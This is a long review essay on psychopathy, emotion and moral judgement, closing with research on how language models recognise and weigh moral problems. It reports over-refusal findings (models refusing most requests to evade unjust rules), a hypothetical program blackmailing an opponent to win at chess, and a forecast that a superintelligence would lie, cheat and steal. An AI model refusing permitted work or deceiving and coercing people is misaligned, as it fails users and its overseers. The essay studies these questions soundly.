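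Some of what psychopaths say about morality sounds second-hand. When Blair and his colleagues asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some replied, "It's not socially acceptable." Age may also matter. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits. It suggests that the adults may have matured or simply learned to make a better impression.

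Tovar-Bohórquez holds that we should infer a psychopath's true judgement mainly from how he typically behaves. If that rule applied to everyone, a man who drinks every night and despises himself for it would count as approving of drinking. The rule also settles by definition whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and do it anyway, which is the question the experiments were meant to answer. Tovar-Bohórquez acknowledges that his theory has no direct experimental support so far.

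*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an indirect test of whether people with psychopathic traits merely recite social norms. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If those with psychopathic traits were only reciting norms, the two questions should have produced much the same answers from them. The review concludes that their unusual answers reflected both different personal standards and a different understanding of society's standards. So they seem to have been giving their own views, at least in part. However, online workers have less reason than prisoners to hide such views.

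### Brain damage before and after learning

Psychopathic traits usually appear early in life, which makes it hard to tell whether weak feeling interferes with learning morality or only with using it. Comparing people who had brain injuries at different ages can help separate these possibilities. According to NEJM Clinician (2007), people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, feel less empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and their bodies respond less to emotionally charged pictures.

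An experiment published in 2007 compared six people who had suffered this damage as adults with twelve healthy people and twelve who had damage elsewhere in the brain. According to Cima and colleagues, the six judged harm at a distance much as others did, but were more willing to accept hands-on harm when it would bring large benefits to other people. This is good evidence that emotion affects some difficult moral judgments, but it does not suggest that the patients could no longer tell right from wrong.

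People injured in infancy seem to fare worse than people injured as adults, who can usually still explain moral rules even if they manage their own lives badly. In 1999 neurologists described two young adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex. A vehicle had run over one when she was fifteen months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-adjusted siblings. Yet both stole, lied and neglected their own children, and neither showed any guilt. They reasoned about moral dilemmas largely in terms of avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

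Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues later studied patients injured at sixteen or younger. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes the 50 scenarios they used. In some, self-interest conflicted with a simple moral rule. For instance, participants judged whether it would be all right to harm an annoying boss. Patients with early damage approved of such acts more often than any other group, and those injured before five approved most often. Patients injured as adults rarely approved, much like healthy people.

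The obvious interpretation is that people need feeling to learn basic moral rules but can go on applying many of them after it has faded. When a child grabs a toy, the other child's tears and a parent's disapproval make grabbing feel bad. Someone who loses that feeling at forty has already learned the rule.

Early injuries of this kind are rare, so the comparison between age groups probably depends on a handful of people and should be treated with caution. The region also does much more than produce moral feeling. In a review of research on such patients, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list other problems, including difficulty imagining the future, assigning value to options and recognising emotions. The two young adults kept choosing large immediate rewards in a gambling game that had no moral content, so they may have had general difficulty learning from penalties. *Behavioral effects of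 congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* also raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need input from this region to develop normally, in which case an early injury would affect much more than moral feeling.

Taber-Thomas's patients were not indifferent to others either. They approved of most acts such as lying to save people from physical harm, so they seem to have understood that other people's welfare matters, but they had trouble weighing it against their own interests. An agent with no interests of its own would not have that particular difficulty.

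The injuries are also an uncertain guide to psychopathy, because psychopaths' brains usually look normal on ordinary scans. Tovar-Bohórquez cites a 2024 review of brain-imaging research on psychopathy and the medial prefrontal cortex, in which 85.4 per cent of the reported effects were null.

A machine might learn the same rules from written examples without needing to find anyone's tears unpleasant. The patients' cases can't show whether that would work, but they suggest that being told the rules isn't always enough, since the two young adults had attentive parents and plenty of instruction.

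### Autism and the role of reasons

Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) challenges the common philosophical explanation that psychopaths lack concern for others because they lack empathy. Researchers attribute a lack of empathy to autistic people too, she points out, but autistic people don't seem to share the psychopath's amoralism. If morality depended on empathy, both groups should be amoral. She argues that the moral thinking of some autistic people supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's. These people can work out what they owe to others and be moved by it even if they don't readily pick up what others are feeling. On her view, psychopaths chiefly lack a concern to act on reasons that apply to everyone.

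The argument depends on what "empathy" means, because recognising that someone is upset is different from being troubled by it. Psychopaths are often good at recognising distress, which helps them manipulate people, whereas autistic people may not notice that a friend is upset but be very troubled when they find out. If so, the two groups don't have the same deficit, and Hume could say that autistic people still have the part of sympathy that matters for morality.

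Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) challenges the premise more directly, questioning whether autistic people lack moral empathy in the way philosophers claim. It suggests that non-autistic people are bad at empathising with autistic people. Other philosophers have asked whether a commitment to rules is really a moral concern, since a person might be attached to whatever rules he learned. That worry also applies to the many non-autistic people who follow the rules they grew up with and feel uncomfortable when someone breaks them.

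Even with these corrections, Kennett's argument shows that a person can be a conscientious moral agent without quickly catching other people's moods. This removes one reason to think that machines would have to mirror human emotions. But autistic people can be hurt, feel guilty and care very much about fairness, so they are not examples of moral agency without feeling. The concern for reasons that Kennett describes might itself be one of Hume's calm passions.

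### Are AI systems psychopaths?

Several newspaper headlines have called AI systems psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, takes the comparison seriously as a question for moral philosophy and criminal law. She compares "successful" psychopaths, who plan carefully and hold down good jobs, with AI agents built to achieve a goal as well as possible. She thinks both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can work out effective ways to achieve their goals. Both can also recognise emotions in others and imitate them.

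Nerantzi says that psychopaths are conscious human beings who could in principle have felt guilt, whereas she sees insufficient evidence that AI systems are conscious or can feel anything. She also says that AI agents pursue goals that others have set and cannot choose or reassess them.

That last difference also undermines her description of both of them as rational calculators of their own interest. A confidence trickster wants money, admiration or excitement for himself. If a program blackmails its opponent because someone told it to win at chess, it has done something terrible, but not out of selfishness, since it would have pursued a charity's goals just as single-mindedly. Lacking guilt removes a restraint, but how much harm follows depends on the agent's goals. If a language model judges well but acts badly, its conduct may therefore need a different explanation from a psychopath's.

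The evidence that psychopaths lack moral understanding is also weaker than the comparison requires. Nerantzi relies partly on Blair's early finding, which later studies did not support. One of her own examples suggests that people without emotion make poor decisions. Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, was a businessman until a brain tumour and the surgery for it damaged his frontal lobe. Afterwards he was emotionally numb, took irrational risks and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment. If AI agents can plan well without emotion, they are not much like Elliot, and successful psychopaths presumably have more feeling than headlines suggest.

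Psychopaths also grow up among people who care for them, punish them and expect things of them, whereas a language model acquires moral vocabulary mostly from text. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) states that "Models have no childhood". When a model uses the language of rights and universal principles, it has not reached a stage of moral development as a person might. Larsen recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Jesse Prinz that is closer to a model's situation than psychopathy is. Mary grows up alone, without moral feelings or beliefs, and then learns about ethics by reading the great moral philosophers. Prinz thinks that she will not hold a genuine moral view until something she has read about disturbs or pleases her. A rationalist would say that an argument might already have convinced her, so the story does not settle the disagreement.

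Researchers have started to use the same materials to study people with reduced moral feeling and language models. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) took its ten transgressions from Aharoni's research on moral and conventional wrongs, and had people compare explanations by GPT-4 with human ones. The worry about second-hand verdicts also applies to the model, and there is even less of a record of its behaviour outside the test to check its answers against.

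The comparison is more useful for thinking about responsibility. Most legal systems hold psychopaths criminally responsible, on the grounds that they know what they are doing and can reason about it. Yet many writers deny that an AI system could be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Nerantzi argues that we should treat this lack consistently, so if it doesn't excuse a psychopath, it is not enough to excuse a machine. Other differences might still excuse the machine. For example, punishment can deprive a psychopath of something he wants, but it is unclear what it would mean to punish a system that cannot suffer.

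Steven Byrnes uses the comparison to make a forecast. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that a future artificial superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. He imagines an optimist objecting that neither humans nor present language models are like that. A reader's comment suggests a further argument for the optimist, that systems built on imitating humans could keep human-like goals as they become more capable. But the comment also notes that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, so the influence of imitation may not last. Byrnes and the optimist can agree that the system would feel no guilt while disagreeing about what goals its training would give it.

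## Experiments on how ordinary people judge

Psychopaths give mostly ordinary answers to moral questions, but we can learn little from this about how ordinary people reach theirs. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people judge by changing the details of a story or the state of the person reading it. Some experiments suggest that people judge by feeling and find reasons afterward. Others suggest that many people judge an act by something like the terms everyone involved would accept.

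### Verdicts without reasons

In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of taste or convention, but most other participants thought they were morally wrong. Among those who did, how much an act would bother them predicted their judgment better than how harmful they thought it was.

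Haidt and two other colleagues then interviewed roughly thirty students at the University of Virginia. The best-known story they used was about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. Most of the students said this was wrong. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the pair had used contraception and had not been harmed. Many gave up one reason after another but still said it was wrong, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people usually sense that an act is wrong and then look for arguments, as a lawyer does for a client.

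Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many readers don't believe the siblings will be fine. Someone who thinks Julie and Mark took a stupid risk has a reason to condemn them, just as we condemn a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. When the researchers excluded people who held such reasons, hardly any dumbfounded people were left. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that someone based their verdict on it. When they counted only reasons that people stated themselves and applied consistently to other cases, dumbfounding reappeared.

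So the effect is probably real, but it is weaker evidence for feeling than Haidt supposed. Being unable to explain a judgment doesn't show that it came from emotion, just as most people can't state the rules of grammar they follow when they speak. Even the link between people's verdicts and being bothered may not require feeling, since *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* finds a similar link in the answers of language models.

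### Brain scans and bitter drinks

In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people as they judged dilemmas like the trolley and footbridge cases. Brain areas that other researchers had linked to emotion were more active when the harm was hands-on. People who approved of hands-on harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. In a larger study in 2004, areas linked to deliberate reasoning were more active when people approved of a terrible act to save a greater number of people, such as smothering a crying baby to hide a group of villagers from soldiers. Greene proposed that people have a quick emotional reaction against the act but use slower reasoning to count the lives at stake.

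In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues found that the timing evidence depended on a few stories in which almost everybody quickly rejected the harm, and that the effect disappeared without them. Guy Kahane and colleagues then scanned people judging a wider range of cases, including some where the intuitive answer had the better consequences. The differences in brain activity had more to do with whether an answer was intuitive than with whether it favoured the greater number. Each brain area also has several functions, so activity in one is an uncertain sign of emotion. The patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who accepted more hands-on harm, are better evidence for Greene, because they lack something that normally affects the verdict.

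A more direct test is to give people a feeling and see whether they judge differently. In experiments that Simone Schnall and colleagues published in 2008, people answered moral questions near a foul smell or at a filthy desk. Those who paid most attention to their bodily sensations judged more harshly. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 students a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those who had the bitter drink judged most harshly.

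Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 such experiments in 2015. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect. The effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eleven research groups later repeated the drinks experiment with 1,137 people and found no reliable effect.

These results count against the claim that a nasty smell can change people's moral views. They count less against sentimentalism, because the disgust in these experiments had nothing to do with the act being judged. Hume thought that people correct their verdicts for how near or far away someone is, and he could say that they also discount a bad taste in the mouth. His view requires that indignation at the act itself affects the verdict, but experimenters would find it very hard to change a person's indignation at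 an act without also changing what he believes about it.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, though one vote almost never matters, staying at home is usually legal, and few people find it disgusting. When asked why, they often say, "What if everybody did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people really judge this way.

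In their main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. The fish can survive if fewer than three people use it, but will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook. He has asked the others and knows that none of them will use it, so he can do so without harming anybody. In the first version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the second, they would all like to, but hold back because they worry about the lake. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44 per cent in the second.

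Perhaps people took the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. A further experiment therefore used a scenario in which the others would all have liked to use the hook but refrained out of loyalty to traditional fishing. They knew of no danger to the fish.

| Would the others like to use the hook? | Could the fish die out? | People who found John's act acceptable |
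|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 76% |
| Yes, but they hold back for the lake's sake | Yes | 44% |
| Yes, but they hold back out of tradition | Yes | 51% |
| Yes, but they hold back out of tradition | No | 93% |

The first two rows come from 608 people and the last two from 250. Levine and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people compare two imaginary worlds. In one, nobody feels free to use the hook. In the other, everybody does, and the n people who want to use it go ahead. If U is how well things go for everyone together, the chance that a person accepts John's act is

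1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β)),

where τ is how strongly the difference between the worlds affects the verdict and β is a general leaning towards strictness. Counting only those who want to act avoids a silly result. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but dentistry is permissible because few people want to do it.

A selfish John might ask only whether he would be worse off if everyone felt free to do the same. To test whether participants judged his act this way, the researchers made him the owner of a tour boat who wants to use a new motor oil. If everyone used it, the fish would die, which would ruin the fishermen but not John. People still objected much more when the fishermen wanted to use the oil too. In that case 42 per cent found John's act acceptable, compared with 71 per cent when the fishermen didn't want the oil. So participants were not asking which rule would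 serve John's interests. This counts against reading the results as support for strict contractarianism, though they fit both contractualism and a utilitarianism that judges rules by their effects.

Not everyone reasons this way. When each participant judged six versions with different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always accepted John's act and 18 per cent never did. Only the other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where enough people were interested to endanger the fish. The formula fitted this group well, with the same τ and β whether the fish died out at seven users or at thirteen. The experimenters had excluded half of the people they recruited for this study for failing questions about the story. The effect was weaker still among children aged four to eleven. Given two such stories, 143 children answered both the same way. Of the 37 who gave different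 answers, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one.

### Painting the neighbour's house

When an action affects only a few people, one can imagine asking them. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) describe this as virtual bargaining, in which people judge whether someone may break a rule by imagining what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue or cutting down a tree. Participants were more likely to think Hank could accept when the stranger offered more, and when the damage was of a kind for which other participants said they would want less compensation. Asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour, many chose half the money, and others chose roughly enough to make up for the damage.

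A person who wanted to do the most good might also accept a million dollars to paint someone else's house. To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed the story so that Hank picks a stranger called Steve from the phone book and can't reach him before deciding whether to paint his house. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house somebody else painted by mistake. Someone who wanted to maximise welfare should tell Hank to take the million and give it to charity, while someone who just cared about people with unwanted paint should treat Steve and Carol alike.

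Of 163 participants, 42.3 per cent thought Hank should accept and pay Steve, and none thought he should pay only Carol. About a tenth wanted him to pay both, and 1.8 per cent chose charity. This is good evidence that many people thought Hank owed Steve something because he was painting Steve's house. But 41.7 per cent said he should refuse, and in the earlier experiment about 60 per cent rejected every act they were asked about.

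People were also more willing to have Hank accept and share the money if the neighbour was a reasonable man who would probably agree than if he was an unreasonable one who would refuse even a deal that left him better off. The effect was borderline in a first sample of 145 people but clear in a second of 582. This fits poorly with Scanlon, who asks what a person could *reasonably* reject. Participants seem to have given some weight to an unreasonable refusal, perhaps because it was still the man's own house. Some may have asked simply whether the owner would mind, rather than what bargain the two would strike.

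### Cheaper and dearer ways to reach agreement

People sometimes imagine a bargain, sometimes add up consequences and sometimes just apply a rule. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that all three are often ways of approximating the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate. "Resource-rational" means that people trade accuracy against time and effort.

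Actual negotiation is the most accurate method, but it takes the most effort. You can save effort by imagining the negotiation, as when you wonder whether a colleague would mind your taking a snack from her desk, or by remembering what people agreed last time. You can also settle more than one case at once. Friends, for example, may reach an understanding, usually unspoken, about how much each one's welfare counts, and then do whatever is best on those terms. Following a rule such as "wait your turn" takes the least effort, because people can apply it without thinking about anybody's interests.

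The agreement need not produce the greatest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person creates the most value, $20, but the first would never agree. A standard solution by John Nash picks the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Each person then gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. Gauthier's rule of equal concessions gives the same answer.

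*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the theory as a design for AI. It scores each method of making a decision by taking the expected product of everyone's gains and subtracting a penalty for the effort the method takes. Suppose two flatmates have a rule about cooking that gives them gains of 3 and 4, while thinking afresh would give them 3 and 5. If the penalty is 1 for applying the rule and 5 for thinking, the rule scores 11 and thinking scores 10. If every gain were three times as large and the penalties stayed the same, thinking would score 130 and the rule 107. People should therefore think harder when more is at stake, or when a case is so unusual that the old rule fits it badly.

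The blue-house experiment fits that prediction poorly. The stranger's offer was highly unusual and the stakes went up to a million dollars, yet most people stuck to the rule about property. Levine and colleagues suggest that these people may value rule-keeping in general, or may have assumed that the neighbour would be furious. Both are possible, but if the theory can also count a flat refusal as a bargain, it is hard to see which answers would refute it. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, a 2026 commentary on the theory, also questions whether computing capacity alone determines which method people use.

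Other critics question whether what rational bargainers would accept is what people consider moral. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two such outcomes, and over 80 per cent judged one of them immoral. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates contractarianism with contractualism, and that people bring standards of fairness to a bargain instead of getting them from it. Gauthier had the same difficulty with the sawdust in the stream. A desperate worker may accept a miserable wage because he has no better option, yet many people think the employer wrongs him. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the example and suggest that people may be applying rules that would suit a whole society, in which anyone might end up as the weaker party.

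### Where feeling and agreement come apart

Feeling and imagined agreement would often produce the same verdict. Hank could work out what his neighbour would accept, or he could picture the man coming home angry and ask what would calm him down. *When rules are over-ruled* discusses the theory that anger is a kind of bargaining, a demand that someone give more weight to one's interests. On that theory, Hank would owe money to Steve but not to Carol, because only Steve has a reason to be angry with him. In the lake case, too, a participant might simply have resented John for taking something that the others wanted and could not all have. Levine and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from emotional reactions, but their experiments varied the story and did not vary or measure resentment.

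The footbridge case doesn't separate the two either, because the imagined agreement depends on what the parties know. If six people had to choose a rule before learning which of them would be on the bridge and which five on the track, they would choose pushing, because it would give each of them a five in six chance of survival, while not pushing would give each a one in six chance. If they already knew their places, the man on the bridge would refuse that rule.

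The case of Julie and Mark is a better test. Both agreed, nobody else knows, and so few siblings want to do the same that little would change if all of them felt free to. Imagined agreement should therefore permit what they did, and Levine and colleagues concede that their theory does not explain why people condemn consensual incest. But the test depends on readers believing that no harm was done, and Royzman points out that many don't.

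I would use a stray dog instead. A man tortures it in a cellar, nobody will ever find out, and nobody would have missed the dog. He clearly harms it, and it has nothing to bargain with. Lloyd's *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* lists judgements about animals among those the theory cannot easily explain. Its defenders could say that people first agreed to show concern for one another and then extended that concern to dogs out of habit. But then people should be ready to drop it once they noticed that the dog had nothing to offer, much as some dropped the rule about property once they saw that Steve would gain. I doubt that many would. Sympathy is a simpler explanation of why people condemn the torture. An agent that lacked sympathy but was very good at predicting agreements would have to learn from some other source that the dog's pain counts.

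## How well language models recognise and judge moral problems

A language model has another way to learn that a dog's pain counts, because it was trained on much of what people have written about cruelty to dogs. If models feel nothing, they offer a fairly direct test of whether moral judgement needs feeling. But good answers to moral questions may not be enough to show that a model is making moral judgements.

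### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026) distinguishes moral competence from moral performance. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason. If a model told the farmer to stay, but only because stories about promises usually end that way, it would be performing well without being competent.

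Haas and colleagues distrust good answers partly because a model may imitate reasoning it isn't doing. Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that models have essentially memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. Models' answers can also depend on trivial details. In one case, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply.

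A good test should therefore change both details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding her surprise party. Whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Moral standards also vary between cultures, so no single answer key will suit a model that people use all over the world.

May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but the philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). He separates analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). He is increasingly confident that models have analytical competence, at least when they consider one case at a time.

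### Advice that people like

The earliest evidence came from studies that asked people to compare a model's moral advice with a human's. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". Members of the public, business students and a panel of academics and clergy saw no significant difference in usefulness. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no difference in nuance.

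Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that the 299 American adults in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by undergraduates on almost every measure. The participants did not know which explanations were GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

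These ratings show that people like the advice, which matters if they are going to follow it. But a model trained on years of advice columns could get high ratings by imitating them, whether or not it had weighed the moral considerations.

### An unstated problem

Suppose a man asks a model only for help wording a polite letter to add him to his 84-year-old mother's bank account. He mentions that he has just repainted her kitchen. He says he will sign for her because forms confuse her, and that he would rather not bother his brother, who fusses about money.

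Many people who make such a request are just trying to help. To notice that something may be wrong, the model has to know that the bank will take a signature as the mother's agreement, and that a joint holder can usually empty an account. It has to connect her confusion, the signature and the brother who won't hear about it, although each could be innocent alone. It also has to notice that the man never says his mother wants this, and that the kitchen is irrelevant.

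The model then has to decide how serious the problem is. Accusing the man of theft would be unfair, but writing the letter without comment might help him steal from her. A sensible reply would ask whether she has agreed, explain that he can't sign for her without legal authority, and offer to draft a letter asking the bank how she could authorise him. Most of the problem would disappear if she had asked for the change and would sign the form herself. The reply should stay the same if the only difference were that he had repainted the bathroom instead.

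A typical test question would ask whether Tom should forge his confused mother's signature to get at her money, and the moral problem is easy to find. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who write such cases make it easy by leaving out irrelevant details, using words such as "steal", and ending with an explicit dilemma.

To see how much this helps, they gave six models twelve published cases and had 590 people compare the models' analyses with one another and with analyses by laypeople. Four models did better than the laypeople at identifying the morally important features, and none did worse. In a second experiment, they used twelve new cases with irrelevant details and less loaded language. Three models did worse than the laypeople and none did better. By their estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53 per cent of comparisons with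 a layperson on the published cases, but 41 per cent on the new ones. The comparisons somewhat favoured the laypeople, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than laypeople.

Newer models are better at handling distractions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then listed them again with distractions added, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61.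 A much smaller model fell to roughly that level under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect failure.

This July 2026 result is good evidence that distraction no longer misleads the best models. It can't show whether they notice more than people do, because it compares each model only with itself. A model that overlooked the same important feature both times would still score well. Lazar writes that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying what matters in written cases. This claim goes beyond what the 2025 experiments found, because in the one that included philosophers, no model outperformed the laypeople.

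The instructions in these tests also tell the model that there are moral features to find, a hint the man with the letter doesn't give. Lazar accepts that whoever condenses a real situation into a short text has already done most of the noticing, and his group has started testing models on first-person video. The group has labelled 190 clips but has no human results to compare with.

### Giving reasons and weighing them

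*MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasons models give as well as their conclusions. Philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, such as mentioning a particular person's interests, and a program checks how many of these criteria a model's answer meets. The best models scored about 60 to 70 per cent. No human took the same test, so it is hard to say whether these scores are poor.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to do the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. The table shows how much of the philosophers' criteria each model covered in 100 cases, first when writing criteria and then when analysing the dilemma.

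| Model | Writing criteria | Analysing the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know much more about moral considerations than they show in their analyses. They also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so part of the shortfall was due to the rubrics.

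The bottom two rows call for caution, because Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro when it wrote criteria but far less when it analysed the dilemma. If a weak model can match a strong one at writing criteria, the task may mostly involve listing everything that could be relevant. An analysis has to pick out what matters most in the case, and the stronger models are clearly better at that.

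*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) placed explanations given by 13 language models on a scale of moral development whose highest stages appeal to general principles. The models' explanations clustered in the top two stages, unlike people's. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for choices typical of a lower stage. The paper suggests that the models may be engaging in "moral ventriloquism", using the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning.

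Another approach is to look for signs of weighing in a model's choices. If a model rates disloyalty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disrespect, it should rate disloyalty as worse than disrespect. Otherwise no ranking of wrongs could have produced its choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of five models, including GPT-5.2. In twelve sets of questions, each model repeatedly picked which of two wrongs was worse, with the wrongs drawn from seven kinds.

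Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted some ranking, but only eight did so decisively. Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the wrong that Grok had ranked worst dropped to second from last. Averaging hid these inconsistencies and made four of the five models seem to share nearly the same ranking. Any study that reports only a model's average moral values could be describing a ranking that the model never uses.

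These results are better than they may sound. Random choices would have fitted a ranking in fewer than one set in 400. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a ranking in ten of its twelve sets, six of them decisively. Wasson and colleagues also read off the answers before the models could reason, so they may have underestimated what the models can do. The order of options affects people's moral choices too.

Emotional stories unrelated to a case can also affect a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that such stories shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the case was fairly clear. Kilov and colleagues used the same stories in their 1,000-case test and found that the models' lists of features stayed much the same. So a model may identify the right features even when an irrelevant story affects its verdict.

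Lazar thinks language models' main weakness is now inconsistency across cases. His group gave models sets of seven statements, each describing more of some good thing than the last, and compared each statement with the same alternatives. A consistent model should prefer a statement more often as the amount it describes increases. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this measure. A model trained only to predict text scored 10 per cent.

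### Condemning and helping

A model may help a user do something it condemns. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5) on harmless but taboo acts. The models condemned these acts slightly less than people do and were less inclined to prevent them. In a second study, where GPT-5 could act on users' requests, it consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them when asked. It refused every time in a control case where the user had openly malicious aims.

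The paper treats this as a failure to turn moral judgement into action. But a decent person might do much the same. Someone can think it wrong to eat a dead pet and still tell the owner how long to cook it, since it is his dog and nobody gets hurt. The help therefore doesn't prove that the condemnation was insincere, though it may have been.

The opposite happens when users want to get around a bad rule. In *Blind Refusal* (April 2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested 18 versions of current models on 1,290 such requests. In one, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. Some rules were unjust or absurd, some came from people with no authority to make them, and others were sound but deserved an exception. As a control, some requests concerned fair rules that users had no good reason to break.

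The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules, and 59.6 per cent even where helping required no dangerous knowledge. They did distinguish somewhat between bad and fair rules, since they helped with only 4.2 per cent of the requests to evade fair ones. The versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 8 to 11 per cent of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent, but also with a third of the requests about fair rules. Claude and Gemini distinguished best between the two kinds of request.

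More than half of the refusals included some discussion of what might be wrong with the rule. Lazar concludes that the models can reason about bad rules and that their later training makes them too deferential to authority. But another model identified these discussions, and human reviewers thought it counted too many, so the gap between reasoning and conduct may be smaller than it looks. A cautious adviser might also refuse after hearing only one side of the story, but that can't explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude, which were given the same side, differed so much in how often they helped. These figures are for models from early 2026, and newer versions may behave differently.

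### Did the models inherit it?

Lazar asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. Such a system would refute the version that says nobody can judge morally without having moral feelings of their own, but it would not show that human judgements come from anything other than feeling. It would also count against Véliz's prediction that no machine without feelings will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately. The evidence already counts somewhat against the part about identifying problems, at least when somebody has written them down.

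One way to avoid the problem is to define competence more strictly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models don't have it. That is true, but a sentimentalist who relies on this definition assumes what the test was meant to find out.

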